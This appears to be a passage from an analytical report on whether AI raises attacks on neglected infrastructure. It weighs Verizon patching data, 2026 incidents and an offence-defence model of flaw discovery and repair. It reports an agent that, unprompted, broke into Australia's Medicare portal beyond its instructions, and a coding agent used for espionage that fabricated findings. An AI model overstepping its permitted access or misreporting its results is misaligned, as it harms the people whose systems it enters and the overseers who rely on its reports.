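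Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has better evidence on whether attackers ever stopped using old flaws. In the 12 months to February 2026, one of Verizon's research partners detected exploitation of 991 of the 1,526 flaws then on CISA's list. For nearly half, the activity was persistent, meaning it was detected on 96% of days on average. Four in five of these persistently exploited flaws dated from before 2024. Attackers were evidently using many old flaws almost every day, so late detection could plausibly explain much of what VulnCheck found. But all these flaws were prominent enough to be on CISA's list, and more obscure ones may have a different history.

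Verizon also modelled how attackers return to a flaw, using about 1.4 million observations over six years. The chance of new exploitation within the next 30 days roughly halves once a flaw has gone 30 days without exploitation, halves again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year it is about the same as for a flaw with no recorded exploitation. Verizon attributes this to attackers being able to maintain only so many exploits and scans at once, and warns that AI could remove this limit. If it does, attackers should return more often to flaws that have long gone unexploited. That would be stronger evidence of this change than a rise in the number of old KEVs, because it would come from flaws that somebody was already monitoring.

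For now, late detection explains the old flaws at least as well as new interest in neglected systems does. But the test is weak, because few monitoring firms run sensors that imitate rare equipment.

### How long repairs take

Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches that Verizon analysed, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the rapid growth of AI-assisted flaw-finding. It says the rise is more likely due to slow or incomplete patching of known flaws.

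Verizon's repair data for 2025 cover flaws on CISA's list that scanners found in the systems of more than 13,000 organisations. The organisations fully repaired 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They repaired another 58% on only some machines and left 16% untouched, up from 12%. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

Verizon's 43-day median covers only completed repairs. A median that included unfinished repairs could not be calculated, because about three quarters of the flaws were still present on at least one machine. Verizon also counts from when a scanner detects the flaw, whereas Rapid7 counts from publication, so subtracting Rapid7's five days from Verizon's 43 does not give the attackers' lead.

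*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a much shorter median repair time of nine days. Its data come from Qualys, the security firm that supplied Verizon with over a billion repair records. Qualys times the repair of each machine separately, while Verizon's 43 days run until an organisation has repaired every affected machine. If an office patches 99 of its 100 computers on the ninth day and forgets the last, its median per machine is nine days but it never completes the repair. Attackers stole Equifax's records through one application that the company had missed in this way.

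In the Qualys records, 35% of cases were still open after 28 days in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or some 47 million cases, seemed unlikely ever to be closed under current practices. Abbasi attributes the slower closure rate in 2025 to a larger workload, since the number of cases rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025. Over the same period, the backlog after 28 days fell from about 45% to 35% of all cases but grew from 31 million to 184 million, which left attackers with six times as many openings.

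Verizon's figures support this explanation. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to repair in 2025, up from 11. Organisations closed 63.7 million cases before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024, but these made up only 12% of the total, down from 17%.

In each of four years, between 60% and 70% of cases were still open after seven days, regardless of the size of the workload, although US federal agencies must fix some flaws within three days. Verizon suggests that this may be a natural speed limit for patching, but four years of similar results don't show that organisations were unable to go faster. Abbasi goes further and argues that no gradual increase in staff or tools will close the gap. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells automated repair.

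None of these figures describes a typical small utility. The data cover only organisations that run a vulnerability scanner, and only flaws on CISA's list. A town with no security staff probably doesn't have a scanner, and its rare controller may have no CVE entries. Repair rates for neglected infrastructure are presumably below 26%, but nobody seems to have measured how far below.

Even weaknesses that need no patch can last a long time. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems. When a flaw does need a patch, someone has to write it first, and software companies with mature development processes typically took six to seven months to correct half of the flaws they had found in the most common categories of their own code.

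### When no repair is coming

Between June and October 2025, Verizon's scans found 45,000 to 50,000 cellular modems that were no longer supported and had a management page open to the internet. Utilities and mining companies use modems like these to connect remote equipment, and attackers have been using the modems to relay attacks on other targets.

Suppose somebody had published a flaw on 1 June 2025 that affected both these modems and a supported model in an office. If the office had detected the flaw that day and taken the median 43 days to repair it, it would have finished on 14 July. Attackers who started after five days, on 6 June, would have had more than five weeks to break in. If they had needed 80 days, they would have started on 20 August, after the office had installed its patch. The old modems would have had no patch and would still have been online in October, so attackers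 could have broken into them in either case.

The extra 75 days protect the office because it repairs the flaw in that time. They only postpone the attack on the modem unless the owner disconnects or replaces it by then, and Verizon describes these devices as hard to replace even for well-intentioned organisations. Attackers also don't have to wait for a new flaw, because many of these modems have factory passwords or publicly known vulnerabilities.

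## Have attackers used AI against neglected infrastructure?

US agencies say attackers have used AI to write tools aimed at industrial controllers. But there is no public evidence that AI agents carried out any of the 2026 attacks on water systems, a small British power plant or supermarket freezers. No one has shown that the attackers would have ignored these targets if AI hadn't made them easier to attack.

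News reports often treat three claims as one: that AI helped write the tools, that AI carried out the operation, and that AI made the target worth attacking. Each needs different evidence. Investigators can examine a tool for signs that a model wrote it, or the AI company may find the request in its records. To show that an agent carried out the operation, investigators need some record of who or what chose the steps. The third claim matters most for neglected infrastructure, but it is the hardest to support because it depends on what the attackers would have done without AI.

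| Case | Date in 2026 | Reported effect | AI's part, according to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran-linked campaign against US controllers | from March | disruption and financial loss in several sectors | none reported |
| Minnesota water systems | 26–27 July | one plant offline, faults in other towns | none reported |
| British power plant | July | small generator offline for four days | none reported |
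| Website software | July | many small businesses affected | possible, inferred from the attackers' speed |
| Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers | August (date of warning) | reconnaissance and preparation | AI generated the scripts |
| Supermarket freezers | October–November | spoiled food, 12 countries affected | none reported |

### Iran-linked attacks on US controllers

On 7 April 2026, seven US agencies and departments jointly issued the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). *Cyber Operations* (2026), an unofficial news digest, dates the start of the campaign to March. The agencies updated their warning on 22 July. CISA (2026) reported that by then the attackers had disrupted controllers in water, energy and local government, and victims had lost money. The list of manufacturers whose equipment they targeted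 had grown from one to at least three.

CISA's announcement of the update doesn't mention AI. Chris Butera, a senior official at the agency, described attackers compromising unsecured accounts and devices connected to the internet, which they could do without AI. The 2023 attack on the Pennsylvania water system happened before capable AI agents existed.

Four days after the update, attackers began disrupting more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. On the Monday morning, an operator in Braham found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). The city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, credit the water tower with saving the town.

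Other places were less badly affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept them running manually. South St. Paul and Maple Plain maintained their services after the attack affected automated controls, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency.

The FBI knew of similar incidents in at least seven states by early August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026), and later accounts put the number at 12 or more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency that describes lost water pressure and flooding. US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion.

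None of these accounts attributes any part of the attacks to AI. A few people could have hit thirty systems in two days without it. If we assume, for illustration, that each system took two hours, the attacks would have taken 60 hours of work, or two working days for four people. The attackers could also have reused what they learned at the first site wherever the equipment was similar. According to Cheek, they did not need to exploit a software flaw.

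The Minnesota case is consistent with the third claim but doesn't prove it. Small-town water plants are the kind of target that easier probing should bring within reach. But the United States and Iran were at war in 2026, so Iran had a much stronger motive to disrupt American towns in the same year that AI agents became much more capable. Either change could lead to more attacks on minor targets, and it is impossible to tell from the timing which one mattered.

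### Scripts that AI wrote

The best evidence that attackers have used AI comes from advisory AA26-231A, which US agencies issued on 19 August. The US National Security Agency announced that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in US manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food production and commercial buildings (NSA, 2026).

Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, reports that the agencies called this an evolution in attackers' abilities, "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools. The agencies did not say who the attackers were, but judged that the activity was probably long-term reconnaissance to prepare for disrupting the facilities later.

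This is evidence that AI helped write tools, but not that an agent ran the operation. The NSA's announcement lists possible effects of an attack on a poorly protected controller, such as damaged equipment or a safety incident, but doesn't report that any of them had happened. It also gives no figure for the time or money the attackers saved.

The advisory is only indirect evidence that AI made new targets worthwhile. Siemens controllers are common and heavily used in the defence industry, so a tool that works against them is useful at many sites. A well-funded attacker might have paid to develop one even without AI. But if attacks now require less expertise, people who could never have written such a tool may be able to attack the same equipment. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He also thinks that causing disruption takes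 little effort once the reconnaissance is done. If he is right, the lack of reported damage in August is not very reassuring.

Other specialists who spoke to Sabin (2026) for *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* largely agreed. They said AI had reduced the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment but had not fundamentally changed how attackers get in. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks said attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. That work is the once-per-product cost in Carlini and colleagues' formula. Most of these specialists work for companies that sell security and so have a reason to exaggerate what AI has changed, which makes their restraint on this point more credible.

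Sabin also notes that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied US infrastructure, including its controllers. They presumably had less to gain than newcomers from AI's help with unfamiliar equipment.

Sabin's headline covers the water attacks, the British power plant and the August advisory, but only the advisory contains a specific finding about AI. The NSA's announcement does not connect AI-written scripts to the stopped pump in Braham, though a reader could easily assume a link, and it describes the Siemens activity as one part of a broader threat. The Siemens activity and the pump stoppage could still be related, since CISA had already named Siemens among the manufacturers whose equipment the Iran-linked attackers were targeting.

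### The British power plant

In August 2026, the Sunday Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* attributes the length of the shutdown to the newspaper's sources. The government replied that the incident had affected a small-scale generator and had never put the wider energy system at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). British officials then briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect their sites (Reuters, *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*).

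Very little else is public. Mueller told Sabin that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. He had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents, but he based this partly on the circumstances because so few technical details had come out. Nobody has publicly attributed any of the attackers' work to AI, so this case supports none of the three claims.

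Four days is a long stoppage for the plant's owner, even though it hardly affected the grid. Reports of "limited disruption" generally refer to the effect on the public, but a small operator can lose a great deal in an attack that causes no wider shortage.

### Supermarket freezers

When the second wave of attacks on refrigeration controllers struck in early November, a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity centre told Martin that the attackers might never be identified. France has since blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), published on 13 November by the security firm DomainTools. DomainTools also examines claims by the pro-Russian hacking group NoName057(16).

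The attacks went further than the first reports suggested. By mid-November, DomainTools had counted 11 affected countries besides France, and attackers had also tried to break into British meat-processing plants. In France, they had interfered with cold storage linked to three facilities of the national blood service, where spoiled stock would be more serious than in a supermarket.

DomainTools' summary of the attacks doesn't mention AI. Euronews' *Why are supermarket freezers being hacked across Europe?* (2026) says AI could make such attacks worse in future. The attackers changed temperature and defrosting settings, which takes little specialist knowledge.

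Even so, freezers look more like the predicted victims of cheap probing than anything else attacked in 2026. They are numerous and specialised, and few attackers had shown any interest in them. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cites a count of about 10,300 exposed refrigeration systems worldwide (*CTO at NCSC Summary*, 2026). If France is right about the attackers, they wanted disruption and didn't have to make a profit. But there is no evidence that the attackers would have left freezers alone without AI.

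### Attacks on small businesses' websites

In July 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, warned of a worldwide campaign against content management systems. It rated the warning, *Large-scale exploitation campaign targeting website content management systems (CMS)*, as critical. Many of the Australian victims were small and medium-sized businesses.

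Infosecurity Magazine's *Australian Cyber Agency Warns of Global CMS Exploitation Campaign* reports that the agency thought the speed of the scanning and exploitation could indicate AI-powered tools. Ordinary automation such as Mirai's is also fast, so speed alone doesn't establish that the attackers used AI. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know whether the attackers adapted their methods to individual websites or ran the same ready-made program against all of them.

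Three days earlier, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) had warned small businesses in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) that hackers might use AI to find flaws quickly, especially in websites, and to attack many victims at once. The ACSC may have written that guidance because it had seen the campaign, or it may have interpreted the campaign in light of what it already expected.

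This is the only case that closely matches Carlini and colleagues' prediction about software with few users, since some of the targets were WordPress plugins and many of the victims were small. But the attackers seem to have been able to rely largely on existing work. All 17 flaws on the agency's list already had patches, some many months old, according to iTnews' *Second alert from ACSC in two months shows unpatched CMS bugs*. Attackers had kept heavily exploiting flaws in two plugins after their makers released patches in 2024. Attackers had exploited another flaw for about two months before its patch appeared in April 2025.

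A series of first attacks on obscure plugins, using exploits developed from scratch, would be better evidence for the third claim. Most of the flaws dated from 2025 or 2026, so a few of the attacks may have been of this kind.

A small firm's website can also be more useful to an attacker than the firm's data. Paganini (2026) reports in *Australia Alerts Organizations to Ongoing CMS Exploitation Attacks* that the intruders used hijacked servers as a base for further attacks. A site that holds nothing valuable is still useful in this way, so its owner may be wrong to think that nobody would attack it.

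### How much of an operation agents have performed

The best-known case of AI agents carrying out an operation involved large organisations, not neglected infrastructure. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent for espionage against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as a secret it had discovered.

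The espionage case therefore supports the claim that agents can carry out most of an operation, but not the claim about worthwhile targets, because spies were interested in such organisations long before AI.

Anthropic could describe the division of work because the attackers used its service, where it could examine their activity. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no such record with an AI company. Their victims see only the traffic that reaches them, and a small utility may not keep a useful log of it. An agent could have taken part in the Minnesota attacks without the towns being able to tell, so the lack of any such report is only weak evidence that people did all the work.

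### The Medicare breach, an agent without an attacker

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. No attacker was directing it. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 24 September, the Australian Signals Directorate issued an alert about the risks to organisations from AI misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend.

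The breach supports none of the three claims, which are about what attackers do with AI. The economic theory of why weak systems escape attack doesn't cover it either, because an agent that exceeds its instructions may enter a system that no criminal would consider worth the money, and a low profile would then offer little protection.

It is less clear how much this matters for a pump controller. Straying agents will presumably end up mostly in systems connected with their tasks, and few tasks involve a small town's waterworks. Detection may be the larger concern. The news took about three months to reach a national government, and a utility without security staff might never find out that an agent had entered its systems.

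### Government warnings and incident counts

Officials make stronger claims about AI's overall effect than about its part in particular attacks. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation (iTnews, *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*). In October, the Australian Signals Directorate called AI an "unprecedented" threat (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, 2026).

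Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, made the strongest claim, writing in the foreword to the agency's annual report that AI had been "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape over the past year". Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) gives the report's main figures.

| Australian figures | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents the ACSC responded to | 1,253 | 1,524 |
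| Incidents targeting federal government or critical infrastructure | 461 | 576 |
| Incidents targeting national security or systems of national significance | 50 | 23 |

The total rose by 21.6%, and incidents targeting federal government or critical infrastructure rose by about 25%, but incidents targeting the most important systems fell by more than half. None of the 1,524 incidents put an essential system out of action. The public filed about 82,000 reports of cybercrime, about the same as the year before.

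These counts don't show how much of the increase was due to AI. They cover the incidents the agency dealt with, and some organisations may have discovered an intrusion and asked for help only because the agency warned them. It issued over 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity during the year, almost 80% more than the year before. Australia's reporting year also ended in June, just before the alert about website software.

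In November 2026, Whitehouse quoted the view of Britain's NCSC that by 2028 attackers are "likely" to use AI against known vulnerabilities in the ageing technology of critical infrastructure. British intelligence assessors use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. The NCSC is almost certain that many systems will still be vulnerable to AI tools by then. It also expects attackers to worry less about losing access to a system they have broken into, because replacing it will take little effort.

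The forecast about ageing technology looks cautious because US agencies had already reported, in an August advisory, that attackers were combining AI-written scripts with known vulnerabilities to prepare attacks on industrial controllers. The agencies had not reported any damage from those scripts.

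## Does automation help attackers or defenders more?

The offence-defence balance compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. Military writers have often expressed it as a single ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is three to one, and the attacker should need $6 million to defeat a defender who has spent $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio often changes with the level of spending. For software flaws, they expect extra spending on both sides to help attackers at first and defenders later.

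Cheaper automation has much the same effect as extra spending, because each dollar buys more searching. Their argument is therefore a natural starting point for predicting which side AI will help. It fits software that somebody maintains, but in neglected infrastructure, defenders don't get the later gain unless they repair most of the flaws they find.

### Finding the flaws before the other side does

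Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall does little good because an attacker can go round it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

In the software version, both sides search the same system for flaws, and the attacker gains a zero-day by finding one the defender has missed. When neither side searches much, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, and more searching by both sides gives it more to use. But a fixed program has a finite number of flaws, and once the defender has found most of them, few remain for the attacker.

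If the system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share s of them. The attacker finds 100·s flaws and the defender misses a share (1 − s) of those, so on average 100·s·(1 − s) flaws are known only to the attacker. That is 9 flaws if each side finds 10%, 25 if each finds half, and 9 again if each finds 90%.

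If a system has 100 flaws, then to expect one that the defender has missed, the attacker must find two flaws if the defender has found half of them, ten if the defender has found 90%, and all 100 if the defender has found 99%. When the defender goes from 90% to 99%, the attacker therefore has to find ten times as many flaws.

A falling count doesn't make the system safe, because an attacker who needs only one flaw still has nine to choose from. Even if each side finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker has about a 63% chance of knowing at least one that the defender missed. Well-designed software reduces this danger by forcing attackers to combine several flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, which used four zero-days in Windows.

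### What happens when defenders don't repair what they find

The formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. Suppose instead that defenders repair only a share r of the flaws they find. The attacker can then use

100·s·(1 − r·s)

flaws, including those that the defender knows about and has left open. Verizon's finding that organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws on CISA's list gives a rough value for r, although it doesn't cover everything a defender might find.

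| Flaws the attacker can use, out of 100 | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender repairs all it finds | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Defender repairs 26% | about 10 | about 44 | about 69 |
| Defender repairs none | 10 | 50 | 90 |

The repair rate hardly matters when there is little searching, because the defender knows of few flaws to repair, but it matters more than anything else in the example once searching is thorough. With thorough searching and a repair rate of 26%, the attacker ends up with seven times as many usable flaws as at the start, even though the defender has searched just as well.

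The count peaks when s, the share of flaws each side has found, equals 1/(2r), where r is the share of their finds that defenders repair. If defenders repair everything they find, the peak comes when each side has found 50% of the flaws. If they repair 26%, the formula puts the peak at 192%, which is impossible, so the count keeps rising. The count can fall only if r is greater than one half.

A system may end up worse off even if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. At a repair rate of 75%, the number of usable flaws rises from about 9, when each side has found 10% of the flaws, to a peak of 33, and then falls to 25 when both sides have found them all. To end up no worse off than at the start, defenders would have to repair about 91% of the flaws they find. Better searching on both sides therefore helps well-maintained systems in the long run and harms neglected ones.

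Garfinkel and Dafoe use "the defender" to mean everyone with an interest in patching the system, including its maker. A small utility doesn't have to search its controller for flaws if the maker does so and sends out patches, but the utility still has to install them. Once the maker ends support, someone else might still find the flaws, but usually nobody can supply an official patch. One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions for a later shift towards defence is that a defender who fully covers a weak point can stop attacks there. Knowing about a flaw in an unsupported controller doesn't meet that condition.

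### Changing the assumptions

The illustration makes three assumptions that aren't quite true: the system doesn't change, both sides search equally well, and one side finding a flaw doesn't make the other side more likely to find it.

Real systems change all the time. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' updates and new employees can create openings, and that even a repair can introduce a flaw. Suppose a system gains 10 flaws a year, and its defender finds 90% of the flaws present each year and repairs all those it finds. The number present just before each year's repairs settles at about 11. If the defender repairs only 26% of the flaws it finds, the number settles at about 43. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that changes to a system add flaws, and they expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders find most of the flaws faster than new ones appear.

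Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated searching is certain to succeed. They write about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics also fits ordinary flaws. Defenders eventually close every weakness, with probability 1, if the number of weaknesses is finite, each open one has at least some fixed chance of discovery in every round, defenders repair whatever they discover, and later changes don't undo the repairs. For 100 flaws, each with a 10% chance of discovery per round, their formula gives at least a 95% chance of finishing within 77 rounds. If the system keeps growing, defenders still close each weakness eventually, but there may never be a time when all are closed.

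An abandoned controller fits the assumption of a fixed system better than a modern browser does, because nobody is adding features to it. But this favours attackers, because although its flaws are finite, nobody fixes them, and whatever attackers learn about them stays useful for as long as the controller is in service.

Unequal skill at finding flaws changes the numbers more than the pattern. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders find 10% and repair all of those, attackers can still use 81 of every 100 flaws. If defenders also find 90%, that number falls to 9. But if defenders repair only 26% of what they find, the same improvement in searching lowers the number only from about 88 to 69. In this version of the model, searching by defenders never does harm, but it achieves little without repairs.

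Defenders benefit when attackers find the same flaws as they do. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this may happen more often when both sides use highly optimised tools than when people search in their own ways. If both sides found exactly the same flaws and defenders repaired them all, attackers would have none left to use. But if defenders repaired only 26% of them, attackers could still use about 7, 37 and 67 flaws at the three levels of searching in the table, almost as many as when the two sides' discoveries were independent.

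Researchers have long disputed how much the flaws that attackers and defenders find overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so defenders' searches hardly limit what attackers can use. The most sophisticated analysis Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported this claim but didn't settle it. But that research was mostly about flaws found by people. If attackers and defenders now use the same few AI models, their discoveries may overlap much more, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest measuring this directly.

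The model also assumes that each side keeps its discoveries secret, whereas defenders often announce a flaw when they release a patch. If attackers learned of every flaw that defenders found, then at a repair rate of 26% they could use about 16, 62 and 76 flaws at the three levels of searching. Defenders' searching would then reduce the number of usable flaws only if attackers would have found more than 74% of the flaws by themselves, because defenders leave 74% of their discoveries unrepaired. Below that threshold, searching would give attackers more flaws to use. The calculation exaggerates the danger, because attackers have evidently used only a small fraction of published flaws. But publishing flaws in equipment that owners can't patch does help attackers, and it would help them more if exploits became cheaper.

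### Maintained software and the supply of flaws

Much of the disagreement about AI and security comes from writers having different systems in mind. Two essays on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, can seem to take opposite sides. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025), written with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, warned that AI agents threatened to tip the balance completely towards attackers. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026) is deliberately more optimistic and predicts that AI will favour the defenders of new software, but that attackers will concentrate on older software if defenders can find its flaws and can't reliably patch them.

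Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, makes the best case that defenders of maintained software can find nearly all its flaws. Its post *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that staff had found using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had found no category of flaw that people could discover and the model couldn't, and had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla argues that flaws only people could find gave attackers an advantage, because an attacker can search for months for one flaw while the defender has to worry about all of them. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that attackers lose this advantage if machines can find those flaws cheaply.

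The count of 271 doesn't show that the flaws are running out. An earlier search with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. The better model found many more, as one would expect if plenty of flaws remained, though the two searches may not have covered the same code. Better evidence would be a series of equally thorough searches that found fewer and fewer flaws. Mozilla also warns that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear faster than anyone could find them.

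Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can patch the flaws and get the patches to users quickly. In the worked example, that means r is close to 1. Mozilla can achieve this for many users because it controls the browser's code and can distribute updates. The argument applies to software whose maker is still active, and gives no reason to expect the same result for an old pump controller.

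The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, is less confident about maintained software. Its *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that complex software, as developers currently write it, contains an effectively inexhaustible number of flaws. If so, defenders may never find enough of them to gain the advantage. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100 at random. Attackers will then know about 99 that defenders haven't found. If both sides improve tenfold and find 1,000 each, that number rises to about 900. Further progress by both sides would start to help defenders only after each had found more than 5,000.

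Mozilla and CNAS disagree here about the same kind of system, and nobody has settled the question. The answer may depend partly on the program. Mozilla says it designed Firefox in modules so that people could reason about whether each part works correctly, while CNAS is considering a wide range of software, including much less orderly code.

### Who can afford to search

Older automated security tools cost almost nothing to run once written, which suited defenders because they could use them everywhere. The most capable AI models, by contrast, need a lot of computing for each task and often do better when they run for longer. CNAS argues that defenders may therefore be unable to afford the best tools across their whole attack surface, while attackers need to pay only for the part they choose to attack.

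The absolute price of an AI examination matters at least as much as the ratio between what defenders and attackers spend. Suppose a company has 5,000 systems and a thorough examination costs $100 per system. The company would pay $500,000 to examine them all, while an attacker could examine 50 of them for $5,000. If the price falls to $1, the company pays $5,000 and the attacker pays $50. The company still pays a hundred times as much, but it can easily afford to examine every system.

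CNAS acknowledged that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but worried that each new model starts out expensive, so the richest attacker can keep buying a lead. This is most plausible for states and other wealthy attackers with a particular target. CNAS also said that, as of September 2025, AI probably favoured defenders slightly. It gave more space to the possibility that AI would favour attackers because the consequences would be so serious, not because the evidence for it was stronger.

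The argument about computing costs applies mainly to large, maintained networks. A small water utility has few systems to examine, so even an expensive search might cost it less than replacing one controller. The utility's difficulty is acting on the results.

CNAS's point about reliability is more relevant to small utilities. An agent's mistakes harm attackers less than defenders, especially if attackers don't care about collateral damage. More reliable models would reduce this difference, but a defender would still need more evidence before trusting one with a working plant.

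### Searching, detecting and repairing

The National Academies experts expect attackers to gain first because their tasks are easier to speed up with AI than defenders' tasks are. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, and faster analysis does little to shorten the steps that depend on other people. In the worked example, both sides would find more flaws while the repair rate stayed low.

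The same experts think that, over a longer period, AI could let defenders check their systems continuously instead of occasionally. Software would look for weaknesses, patch them, watch for intruders and respond to incidents, using one constantly updated picture of the organisation's systems. Attackers would find this hard to copy because defenders have better access to their own networks than outsiders do.

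The near-term part of this forecast covers both maintained and neglected systems, but coordination and patching are hardest for neglected ones. The later gain depends on defenders knowing what equipment they have. A utility that doesn't know about a modem an installer added years ago can't include it in continuous defence. Better monitoring could still help protect unsupported equipment, but it can't supply missing patches.

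The experts compare the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Security improved after major incidents, through better software practices, regulation and a larger security workforce. The comparison gives some reason for long-term hope, but many of the exposed controllers in service today never benefited from those improvements.

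Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks defenders have more to gain. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) describes attack as mainly deception and defence as mainly detection, because an intruder has to enter and manipulate a system without the owner noticing. Language models are good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data, which helps defenders detect intruders, but they struggle to produce the original and deceptive behaviour that a difficult attack requires. Large organisations have the most data to analyse, so Maschmeyer expects defenders' advantage to grow with the importance of the target.

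Maschmeyer tests the theory against several well-known cases. In June 2025, an AI system called XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard for finding vulnerabilities, but many of its nearly 1,000 submissions seem to have been fairly basic. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed mostly failed, and it relied almost entirely on existing tools. A small group of activists used AI models to take more than 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but needed over 1,000 prompts to do it. A month earlier, another group had taken more than 15 times as much data without AI.

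These cases support the view that AI made attackers more efficient without making them much more effective, at least up to early 2026. The Mexican comparison is the weakest, because the amount of data a group steals is a poor measure of how hard the attack was. Later tests gave the theory mixed support. GPT-6 Astra barely improved at evading detection, as Maschmeyer would predict, but it and its successor completed AISI's hardest simulated attack. Maschmeyer's claim that AI adds less as attacks become more complex now looks much weaker than the claim about deception. The simulation hardly tested deception, though, because nobody was watching for intruders.

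Maschmeyer and the National Academies experts seem to disagree about detection. He considers it AI's strength, while they count it among the tasks that are hard to speed up. They may mostly be describing different parts of the job, since a model can pick out suspicious traffic in seconds, but somebody may still have to decide whether to disconnect a treatment plant. They agree more closely about timing. The subtitle of another Maschmeyer article, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, pairs short-term opportunities for attackers with a long-term advantage for defenders.

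Maschmeyer's optimism mainly concerns conflict between states and organisations that can afford good defences. The theory also holds only if both sides adopt AI and defenders patch their vulnerabilities. Maschmeyer expects smaller organisations without those resources to become more vulnerable and to suffer most of the AI-assisted attacks. For neglected infrastructure, then, a leading argument that AI favours defenders leads to much the same forecast as the arguments that it favours attackers.

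### Could AI help small defenders most?

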